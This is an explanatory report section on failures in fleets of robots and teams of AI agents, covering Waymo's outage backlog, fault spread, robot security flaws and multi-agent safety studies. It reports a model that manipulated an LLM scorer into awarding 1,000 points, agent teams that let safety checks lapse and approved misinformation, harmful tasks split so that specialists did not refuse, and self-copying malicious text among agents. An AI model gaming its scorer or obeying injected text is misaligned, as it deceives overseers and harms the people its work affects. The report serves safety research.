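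machines per person = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ attention time per request) + 1.

If each machine runs for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can serve 20 machines, helping one while the other 19 run.

This works only if the requests arrive in turn. If the running times and the requests vary at random around the same averages (usually modelled with exponential distributions), queues form and a machine waits about three minutes for help. If all 20 machines call at once, the last one waits 19 minutes. Keeping that wait below five minutes would take four operators instead of one, and three of them would have little to do on an ordinary day.

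A shared cause can also change the formula's inputs. Suppose a disruption makes every machine call for help after four minutes instead of 19. The fan-out falls from 20 to five, but the supervisor still has 20 machines. Each one now runs for four minutes, waits for 15 and gets one minute of help.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, almost a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions or in the middle of them. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog, and delayed responses sometimes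 added to the congestion.

Waymo's account fits the formula's weak point, because every car followed the same confirmation rule and so the same event made many of them ask for help together. The rule dated from the company's early deployment, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages. The case cannot be used to test the formula's numbers, because Waymo's account does not give the number of supervisors, the length of a request or the waiting times. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city and that it was unclear how many were on the road.

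The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some of the delays may instead have occurred because cars had trouble reaching a supervisor at all. More staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car without a signal.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars make for human checks. It began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This should help more than hiring extra staff for a rare peak, and it also helps a car that has no connection, provided the information arrived earlier. But it moves the decision from many separate human checks to one piece of shared software. If the software misjudges a type of junction, every car can make the same mistake there, and fewer people will be checking.

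### The costs of diversity and staged updates

Using two suppliers makes it rarer for all of a site's robots to stop at once, but more common for some of them to stop. Suppose a care home has 20 robots and each supplier's server is down on 1% of days. With one supplier, all 20 robots stop on 1% of days. With ten robots from each of two suppliers whose servers fail independently, all 20 stop on only 0.01% of days, but at least ten stop on about 2% of days. The average number of stopped robots is the same. The second supplier is therefore worth having if losing all the robots is more than twice as bad as losing half. That is probably the case when the robots deliver medicine and the night staff could cover for ten of them but not for 20.

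That calculation assumes that the suppliers are independent. Two brands may rent the same cloud service, call the same LLM or use the building's only internet connection. The home would then pay for diversity but get little of it, so it should check what each robot depends on as well as who made it.

Even genuine diversity has drawbacks. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because it makes systems more complex and invites human error during maintenance. Staff have to learn two emergency procedures and may use the wrong one. Robots from different makers may also use incompatible message formats or maps, or follow different rules about who gives way in a corridor. Nguyen and colleagues point out that learned skills are often tied to one type of body, so engineers have to match up joints and sensors before a different humanoid can use them. A mixed fleet can therefore lose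 part of the benefit of shared learning. Diversity makes most sense where the machines don't need to cooperate closely, or where something simple can back up a complicated device, such as a paper copy of the medicine schedule that staff can still read when a server fails.

A *staged update* limits the damage from another common cause of failure, a faulty new version of the software. The operator installs the new version on a few machines, watches them, and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, most of the fleet is still running the old version. Staging also limits the reach of an update that an attacker has poisoned.

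But small trials miss rare faults. Suppose a new version gives each robot a 2% chance of failing per day, and the operator tries it on five robots. The chance of seeing a failure is about 10% on the first day and only about 50% within a week. A fault that needs an unusual trigger may never appear during the trial. Waymo's confirmation rule could have passed a long trial in San Francisco as long as the power stayed on. So operators also need to simulate rare events for the whole fleet, including the queue of machines waiting for human help.

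During a staged update, old and new versions also have to work together. If the new version changes how robots reserve a corridor, an updated robot and an old one may both act as if they have the right of way. The operator can avoid this by making the new version compatible with the old messages, or by updating robots that work closely together as a group, though the group then shares any new fault. When an update repairs a security hole, staging leaves the machines updated last exposed the longest. An urgent repair may justify a faster rollout if there is a tested way to return to the previous version.

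## How errors and attacks spread from one machine to another

An unrepaired machine can endanger the machines linked to it. Unlike a common-cause failure, a spreading fault moves along the links between machines and can continue after its original cause is gone.

In the care home, a false claim spread when the companion robot repeated the delivery robot's report. A faulty learned skill can also spread, for example if a whole fleet adopts one robot's overly strong grip. Malicious code spreads when an attacker takes control of one machine and uses it to reach others.

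False claims, faulty skills and malicious code need different repairs. A correction can fix a false claim only if it reaches every machine that repeated the claim. To remove a faulty skill, the operator has to retrain the machine or restore an earlier version. Malicious code may block the update that would remove it, so a technician may have to wipe the machine by hand.

### When a fault keeps circulating

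Epidemiologists use a simple model for infections that people can catch more than once, and it can describe machines as well. An infected machine passes the fault to each healthy neighbour at a certain rate. It also recovers at a certain rate, perhaps because someone resets it, and can then catch the fault again. The fault persists if

infection rate per link ÷ recovery rate > 1/λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's *adjacency matrix*. This matrix is a square table with a 1 wherever two machines share a link and a 0 everywhere else. (The λ in the delay rule came from a different table, the Laplacian.)

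Multiplying the table by each machine's chance of infection gives each machine's exposure to infected neighbours. While infections are rare, the fastest-spreading pattern of infection grows at a rate of (infection rate × λ) − recovery rate, which is positive exactly when the condition above holds. If every machine has the same number of links, λ is that number.

Suppose a fault crosses each link at a rate of 0.05 per day and machines recover at a rate of 0.3 per day, or after 3.3 days on average. The ratio of the spread rate to the recovery rate is about 0.17.

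| Network | λ | Threshold (1/λ) | Fault with a ratio of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines in a ring | 2 | 0.5 | Dies out |
| 10 machines, 9 of them linked only to a central one | 3 | 0.33 | Dies out |
| 10 machines, all linked to each other | 9 | 0.11 | Persists |
| 20 machines, all linked to each other | 19 | 0.05 | Persists |
| 100 machines, 99 of them linked only to a central one | 9.95 | 0.10 | Persists |

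In the ring, an infected machine passes the fault to an average of about 0.33 other machines before it recovers. Among ten fully connected machines, the first one infected passes it to about 1.5 others. In the network of 100, almost every machine has only one link, but the fault persists because the central machine keeps catching it and passing it back.

A fault dies out quickly below the threshold and can still die out by chance above it, so it may not persist for long in a group of ten. In the example, a fault that starts in one machine lasts about 14 days on average if all ten machines are connected to each other, and about four days if they are connected in a ring. The threshold matters more in large fleets. Among 100 fully connected machines, with links weak enough that the first infected machine still infects about 1.5 others, a fault that took hold would typically last for years.

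The model also assumes that a machine that recovers can be infected again. A software patch often prevents this, and the fault then runs out of machines to infect, though it may reach many of them first. The model fits false claims less well than malicious code, because an LLM agent might doubt a claim from one source but accept it after three others repeat it.

Since the rates here are invented, the formula is most useful for comparing defences. An operator can remove links, make each link less likely to transmit a fault, or repair machines faster. A check that blocks half of all transmissions would lower the ratio to 0.08, which is enough to stop the fault among 10 fully connected machines but not among 20.

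### False claims passed down a chain

LLMs can distort true information as they pass it on, so falsehoods can enter a network without anyone lying. Hammond and colleagues tested this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions and answers for each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as strictly factual, humorous or for teenagers. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite did equal damage, each one lost about 6% of the remaining facts.

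A wrong answer could mean that a rewrite had changed a fact or left it out, and a version for teenagers might reasonably leave some facts out. The experiment therefore measures lost information better than it measures falsehoods. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the 6% is a poor guide to how much today's agents lose.

Hammond and colleagues present the experiment as evidence about bias as well as falsehood, but they measured only accuracy. They rely on Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) for evidence of bias, who found in a very similar experiment that chains of LLMs can reinforce gender stereotypes. A test of a single model could miss this because each step may add only a little bias.

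A better model would slow the loss of information but not remove its cause. Once a rewrite has dropped a fact, no later machine can restore it without going back to the original. Designers can avoid much of the problem by sending the original along with the summary, or by having each machine read the source directly. The companion robot in the care home could consult the medicine record rather than the delivery robot's account of it. Instructions have the same problem. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents delegate work to other agents, the goal can change along the way, so the last agent may perform the wrong task, even if it performs it well.

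Attackers can also plant falsehoods on purpose. Hammond and colleagues describe three experiments from 2024, all on software agents:

- Gu and colleagues showed that one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, for instance, 20 steps would be enough for a million.
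- Ju and colleagues altered one agent so that it treated false information as knowledge. The falsehood spread through group chats and persisted in the stored material that agents consult, so resetting the original agent would not have removed it.
- Lee and Tiwari found that malicious text could copy itself, because each compromised agent forwarded it to others.

A false claim can act on an LLM agent much like malicious code. Unless it has a flaw, an ordinary program treats a message as data, but an LLM receives information and instructions in the same stream of text and may follow text it was only supposed to read.

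### One bad update in a shared skill

Nguyen and colleagues list the spread of unsafe knowledge across a fleet as one of the risks that networking adds to those of a single humanoid. The epidemic model, in which faults pass from neighbour to neighbour, understates this risk because a server can send a faulty skill to every robot at once.

A fault in a single robot can spread to others. Suppose 20 robots learn how firmly to hold a cup, and a server averages their results. Nineteen report 10 newtons, but the last has a broken sensor and reports 210. The average is 20 newtons, so after the update all 20 robots squeeze twice as hard as they should, including the 19 that had learned correctly. An attacker who controls one robot could cause the same damage by sending a false result.

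The server could use the median, the middle value, which in this case stays at 10 newtons. But the median also ignores unusual values that may be correct, such as 25 newtons from a robot in a home with heavy stone mugs. And it fails if more than half of the robots have the same sensor fault. Real skills are harder to protect than the grip force in this example, because a learned control model may contain millions of numbers, none labelled "grip force". A harmful change can be spread in small amounts across many of them, or affect the robot's behaviour only in rare situations.

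So the operator also has to test what the combined skill does before sending it out, and then release it in stages. The force limit in each robot's safety floor adds protection because it still applies when the new skill calls for too much force.

Restoring the previous version of a skill may not fix a fault permanently, because the next round of training can bring it back if the bad data stay on the server. Robots that used the faulty skill may also have recorded their own behaviour and uploaded it as new examples. To remove all the bad data, the operator needs a record of which robots and which data contributed to each version.

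### Security flaws found in 2026

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed flaws in the Unitree G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid. The flaws let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Part of the cause was a Unitree cloud service that did not check whether an account holder owned the robot. Laflamme called the attack "wormable", meaning that one compromised G1 could pass it to another in range, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

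Laflamme tried this on only two G1s in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before the disclosure, and Laflamme says the check breaks the exact method he demonstrated. Unitree released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

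A test on two robots can show that an attack can cross a link, but not how often that would happen among robots in use, which the threshold depends on. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that two other researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had made a similar claim in September 2025 about a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models, two humanoid and two four-legged. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* replied that spread outside the laboratory would depend on how close robots come to one another, which software versions they run, how their networks are divided and how quickly the maker releases patches.

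That objection is fair for robots that are each kept in a separate home and seldom come within Bluetooth range of another. It is weaker for a warehouse or rental company that parks dozens of identical humanoids side by side every night, because there are many links between the robots and a high chance of infection across each one.

A researcher known as tokay0 found that the digital certificate that identifies a Shark robot vacuum to Amazon's cloud could also be used to command other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region, however far away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. In a test on two vacuums he had bought, tokay0 gained control of the second one. On models that had the hardware, he could see the vacuum's live camera, its map of the home and its Wi-Fi password.

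Over 24 hours he also saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, about 674,000 of which sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that these vacuums were visible on the network and that nobody is known to have hacked them. The figure still gives a rough idea of how many vacuums one stolen certificate might have exposed. The cloud service linked all the vacuums, so the attack did not need to pass from one to another.

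The same central service let SharkNinja, the manufacturer, repair the flaw by changing the permissions in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. But tokay0 says he reported the flaw on 1 March and that it was not repaired until 20 July, 20 weeks later.

More than one company has issued overly broad credentials. IAPP's *Thought for the week* describes an engineer who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a video game controller and found that the vacuum's access token also worked for about 7,000 other vacuums in more than 20 countries.

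On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first results:

| Finding | Records |
|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, all products | 897 of 1,134 (79%) |
| Attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user, robots only | 167 of 255 (65%) |
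| Fix confirmed, robots only | 127 of 255 (50%) |
| Possible serious effect on physical safety, robots only | 81 of 255 (32%) |

These percentages cover only published flaws, so they do not give the chance that a particular robot is vulnerable. Researchers may look hardest for flaws they can exploit remotely. The safety figure is the group's judgement and is not based on demonstrated attacks. Some robot flaws without a confirmed fix may have been repaired quietly. Even so, the gap between robots and AI software, where the group confirmed fixes for 90% of flaws, is too wide to dismiss.

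Slow repairs also help faults spread because they lower the recovery rate. In the earlier example, if machines took 11 days to recover instead of three, the fault would exceed the threshold even in the ring.

### Checking where a claim came from

In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when one simulated robot accepted unsafe instructions, others acted on them. In a provenance check, the receiving machine looks up where a claim came from and what supports it before acting on it or passing it on. Such checks cut the violation rate in the study from 70.0% to 36.6%.

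In the care home, the delivery robot would add its identity, the time and the evidence to the message "dose given". The evidence might be a sensor reading showing that the medicine cup was empty. The companion robot would pass all of this to the nurse. If the only evidence was that a drawer had opened, the software could mark the dose as unconfirmed, and the nurse could ask the resident. Provenance would also show when three robots reporting the same dose all got the information from the delivery robot, so that the nurse doesn't mistake their reports for independent confirmation.

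A complete record can still support a false claim. For example, a robot may report that a patient took their pills because the cup is empty, when the pills actually fell on the floor. A robot under an attacker's control may also send false evidence under its real identity, so proving which machine sent a message does not prove that the message is true. The best protection is evidence from a source that the sender doesn't control, such as a second sensor or a person, but many claims can't be checked this way.

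The record of a claim's source can also get lost. If one older machine in a chain forwards a summary without the source, the machines after it cannot check where the claim came from. Designers can have the receiver treat such claims as unverified, but then it will reject true ones too, including urgent warnings. A sensible compromise is to demand less evidence for claims that make a machine more cautious. For example, a robot can slow down on an unverified report of a person in the corridor, but it should not speed up on an unverified report that the corridor is clear. An attacker could still use this rule to stop a fleet by sending false warnings.

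Using an LLM as the checker creates another weakness, because the checker has to read the suspect text. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on texts that mentioned how LLMs can be manipulated. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score out of 10 from another LLM. In about 4% of cases, the model manipulated the scorer into awarding 1,000, though nobody had told it to cheat. It never tried this when told that a human would do the scoring. Ordinary software that compares a claim with a sensor reading or a database entry does not have this weakness.

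### Narrow permissions

A machine with narrow permissions can do only what its job requires. If the Shark certificate had been valid for a single vacuum, stealing it would have exposed only that vacuum. Narrow permissions complement provenance checks well because they limit the damage even when a check has failed and an attacker is already inside.

Links between machines can make it harder for any one machine to detect that a task is harmful. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to software agents running on GPT-4o. In some tests, one agent had all the tools. In others, a planner divided the work among specialists that each had only some of the tools, so one could click on a web page and another could fill in forms. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that the agents completed.

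| Arrangement | 100 browser tasks | 160 coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 10% | 9% |
| Planner directing one agent step by step | 3% | 25% |
| Planner with two specialists | 38% | 26% |
| Planner with four specialists | 31% | 18% |

On the browser tasks, the single agent refused 75% of the harmful requests at the planning stage, while the team of a planner and four specialists refused 45%. Once the planner split a task up, each specialist saw a harmless-looking step, such as opening a page or typing some text. The team also completed 41 of 42 harmless browser tasks, compared with 39 for the single agent, so a buyer who tested only performance would have seen no reason to avoid it.

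These results do not justify giving every agent every tool, because the harmful requests came from a malicious user and the experiment did not measure how well narrow permissions contain a machine that an attacker already controls. GPT-4o is also an older model. The best arrangement for browser tasks was among the worst for coding, and Hagag and colleagues conclude that no single design is safer everywhere. An operator who restricts what each machine can do should therefore also ensure that some person or system sees the whole task and can stop it.

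Permissions also cannot prevent a machine from doing its permitted job badly. The delivery robot must be able to report doses, so even the narrowest useful permissions would have let it send the false report to the companion robot.

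## Coordination failures in teams with a common task

A team of machines can fail even when every message is true, every part works and nobody is attacking it. Hammond and colleagues count this as miscoordination only if the machines have identical goals, meaning that they all rank the possible outcomes in the same order. Two robots that each need the only free charger have similar goals but not identical ones, because one loses what the other gains. Identical goals are most likely when one organisation deploys all the machines, so miscoordination can occur even where a single operator has authority over all of them. Agents with rival interests, such as those of competing companies, can also fail for other reasons.

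### Claims to the same space or tool

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish four requirements for coordination. *Exclusion* keeps two machines from claiming the same task, tool or space at once. *Precedence* makes an action wait for the one it depends on. *Synchronisation* makes actions happen together when they must, and *agreement* keeps every machine on the same decision, such as the same version of a plan.

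Exclusion can fail even when each machine follows the rules. Suppose two delivery robots in the care home use a shared file to reserve a narrow corridor. If both read the file before either writes to it, both will find the corridor free and reserve it. Designers usually prevent this by combining the check and the reservation into a single step. A server grants the corridor to the first request it handles and refuses the other.

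Robots that wait for one another can end up in *deadlock*, where none of them can move. For example, a cleaning robot in the lift waits for the corridor outside to clear, while a delivery robot in the corridor waits for the lift. Waiting for the space ahead is a sensible rule for either robot alone. The operator can prevent the deadlock by making each robot reserve both spaces before it enters either, but robots then hold space they are not yet using. Making the robots back away after a delay wastes less space, but if both back away and return at the same moment, they will block each other again.

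### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor, and each can keep to its own left or its own right.

| | Robot B keeps left | Robot B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A keeps left** | They pass | They block each other |
| **Robot A keeps right** | They block each other | They pass |

Two robots that meet head-on can pass if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing in the task favors one convention over the other. If a maker trains its robots only with one another, they may learn to keep left, while a rival's robots may learn to keep right. Neither maker would see a problem in its tests, because the robots block each other only when a customer buys both makes. In a home with ten robots of each make, where any two are equally likely to meet, 53% of meetings would end in a blockage.

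Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game with a winner and a loser, a designer can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. This makes such games easier to handle than the corridor case, where neither choice of side guarantees a result.

Trying again may not help if both robots follow the same rule, because they will either both switch sides or both stay, and still block each other. If each robot instead switches at random with a probability of one half, each attempt has a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, so they get past each other after two attempts on average.

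Two robots could coordinate more quickly if one announced its side and the other adjusted. Since they have the same goal, neither has a reason to lie. But they still need a rule for who announces first, and they must agree whether "left" means the speaker's left or the listener's. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but they think it could persist where systems have only a split second to decide or where communication takes too many resources.

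### Cars trained for different countries

Hammond and colleagues tested incompatible conventions in 40 simulations of an emergency vehicle coming up behind two cars on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described each scene in words, and two copies of GPT-3.5 chose the cars' moves. One copy had extra training on US rules, under which drivers make way by moving right, and the other on Indian rules, which the researchers took to require moving left. The copies had no chance to agree on a side beforehand.

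They blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two copies without the extra training.

The 77.5% figure is a poor guide to real roads because Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose opposing rules and left out complex sensors and continuous steering, as they acknowledge. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra training itself. A pair of cars both trained on the US rules would have been a better control. But the result fits the corridor example well, since each car could obey its own rules and still help to block the road.

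The ordinary copies probably had a low failure rate because they were the same model and so tended to make the same choice. Sharing a model makes machines more likely to fail together, but it can also make them easier to coordinate.

### Teams that acted less safely than one agent

LLM agents can usually talk to each other, so they have less trouble agreeing on conventions. But each agent can still leave a necessary check to the others. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often followed their developer's ethical guidelines less closely than a single agent using the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the cause and a remedy.

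The researchers used two programming tasks. In one, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, but the safety goal required treating at least 27, so the agents could not meet both goals.

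In the other task, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The safety goal allowed up to 5% misinformation, and the business goal was five million views. Misinformation attracted most of the views, so these goals also conflicted.

In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coding agents, which could not message one another. All nine ran on the same Claude model. The single agent did the whole job. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' average score fell below the single agent's, over roughly 30 runs of each arrangement.

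| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had both the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task. Better models also seem unlikely to solve the problem on their own. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on their versions of the sepsis and consulting tasks but stayed the same on news.

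"Less safely" needs qualifying. A program that treats everyone gets a perfect safety score at four times the budget, and 31% of the sepsis runs caught every case. The teams that missed more patients also spent less. So the experiment shows that a team trades safety against spending differently from the same model working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because it reflects how an agent that sees the whole problem would decide. That seems reasonable when the alternative is to miss patients with a deadly condition.

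### How the check fell between agents

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Psychologists know it from studies of bystanders in emergencies. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. Claude also recorded whether agents passed the problem to someone else or argued that it needed no fixing. It had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript.

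With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done so. Teams also noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did notice it.

The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across all models, teams scored 24 points below single agents on sepsis. Accounting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap by 84%, to 4 points. Accounting for testing and noticing alone reduced it to 17 points. This suggests that teams lost more by not fixing problems they had noticed than by failing to look for them.

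The 84% figure does not prove causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the team structures but only observed whether agents tested and fixed things. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's final result, which may have influenced its judgement even though it had to provide quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis results but a weak one for the news results.

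Srinivasan and colleagues point out that users often want agents to stay within their assigned task, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. Simply training agents to intervene more could therefore replace one danger with another.

### Chat, reviews and a safety lead

The next table shows how many percentage points each of several changes added to an ordinary team's average safety score across all five models. The last row gives the gain from using a single agent instead.

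| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| One coding agent named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Group chat helped some models far more than others. On sepsis, it recovered 54 of the 59 points Mythos Preview had lost, but Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with group chat than without it.

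Reviews did not reliably help either, whether Srinivasan and colleagues used separate reviewers, had coding agents review each other, or had the manager review the work. Transcripts from Shen and colleagues suggest one reason. Their reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced one. But reviews also failed when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to test the safety of the complete system, so the reviewers' narrow view of the task cannot be the whole explanation.

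The safety lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal and could change any file to do so. In another version, every coding agent was responsible for safety and was told to fix any problem it saw, but this did not close the gap on sepsis. This contrast is perhaps better evidence for diffusion of responsibility than the 84% figure, because the researchers controlled who was responsible.

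The safety specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each agent more cautious in its own part. The two measures may have worked best together because they worked in different ways. On news, however, the lead alone had almost no effect, and even the combination left the team 4 points behind a single agent.

A third set of tasks gave some support for the same remedy. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their ethics score above the single agent's. Other models mostly showed smaller gaps between teams and single agents. All these models came from Anthropic, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent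 gap with two OpenAI models, so the remedy needs testing on other developers' models.

Nobody has tested a safety lead on a team of social robots. In the care home, the equivalent would be one system assigned to confirm that the resident has taken the medicine, with access to the schedule and permission to call the nurse. This would not settle which person is accountable for that system.

### An earlier catalogue of team failures

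The best-known earlier study is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri and colleagues. In its first version, experts identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 tasks, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The catalogue later grew to 1,642 records from seven software frameworks for building agent teams, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports. It has three groups:

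- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores its instructions or repeats steps it has already completed.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information, ignores what another agent tells it, or guesses when it should ask.
- **Verification:** the team stops too early or approves a wrong result.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these groups made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in a version with just over 200 records. Most of the failures therefore came from poor instructions or poor checking, which can also ruin the work of a single agent.

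Cemri and colleagues found that clearer roles and better management of the workflow were not enough to fix the teams. They also argued that better models would not be enough, because even capable members fail in a badly designed organisation. The results from Srinivasan and colleagues fit this view. Because they changed one feature of a team at a time, their results can also show what would have prevented a failure, which the catalogue of what went wrong could not.

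Later work has found gaps in the catalogue. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three cases in which teams had to estimate a probability. In one, agents that criticised each other's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In another, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. Both cases fit the catalogue. In the third, the agents drifted towards a middle value, which matched no single entry.

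*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer catalogue that covers only communication failures and is meant to help detect them early. It draws on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Without a similar count for successful discussions, it is hard to know which of the listed failures make a wrong answer more likely.

### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

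On 16 July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire at an automated grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). More than 3,000 robots worked on a grid at the site, passing within 5 millimetres of each other, according to PCMag's *Robots Collide, Causing Fire at Online-Only Grocer in UK* (2021). About 800 staff left the building and around 100 firefighters attended, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Nobody was hurt. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid but cost Ocado an estimated £35 million in lost revenue, according to InternetRetailing's *Erith fulfilment centre fire costs Ocado an estimated £35m in lost revenue* (2021).

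Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided. If all three were working properly, two of them may have had conflicting claims to the same space. But a broken wheel, a failed brake or a late message could have caused the same crash. The day after the fire began, the fire brigade said its cause was still under investigation.

An earlier fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse shows why it is unwise to guess at the cause of the Erith collision. The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that investigators traced the Andover fire to a battery charging unit, where an electrical fault set a robot's plastic lid alight. The Erith fire is therefore good evidence that a collision in a dense fleet can be costly, but not that miscoordination caused the collision. In Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021*, the chair credited the limited damage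 at Erith to fire protocols introduced after Andover. Such protocols are useful because they work whatever made the robots collide.

### When teams do better

Teams also have advantages. Shen and colleagues found that, with Opus 4.1, teams beat single agents on business goals by 55 points on a 100-point scale in consulting, 16 on sepsis and 9 on news. These figures overstate the benefit somewhat. In the programming tasks, much of the gain came from accepting more missed patients (sepsis) or more misinformation (news). In consulting, single agents scored badly on business goals because they refused unethical requests more often.

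More encouragingly, the teams explored more widely. On sepsis, most single agents used the same simple method, while teams tried a broader range. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues (2024), who found that teams of agents exploited previously unknown security flaws substantially more often than single agents did, a gain in ability that some people will not welcome.

A well-organised team can also be safer. The sepsis teams with both a safety lead and a specification caught about 8 percentage points more cases than an ordinary single agent. But a single agent did about as well when its instructions stressed that it was responsible for safety, so an operator who only wants more caution may not need a team.

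Some jobs need a team of machines. Nguyen and colleagues suggest testing for this by removing one machine and seeing whether the other can still complete its own part. Two robots working at separate stations can, but two robots carrying a load that neither can lift alone cannot. If one machine could do the whole job, the operator can run it alone on the same task to find out whether the team is worth the extra risk. If no single machine could, the operator has to test the whole team and assign someone to check its final result.

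## Conflict, collusion and feedback between machines with different owners

An operator can appoint a safety lead for its own machines, but when machines belong to different owners, nobody can do that unless the owners have agreed on common rules. The owners may also want different results. Two programs can then drive each other into behaviour that neither owner would have chosen, even if both are very simple.

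### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen tracked the prices daily and worked out the rules behind them. The AI Incident Database reprinted his post as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just below it. Some hours later the other seller's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

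0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Nobody recorded the starting prices. If they were $100, it would have taken about 52 rounds to reach the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93, or less than two months at one round a day.

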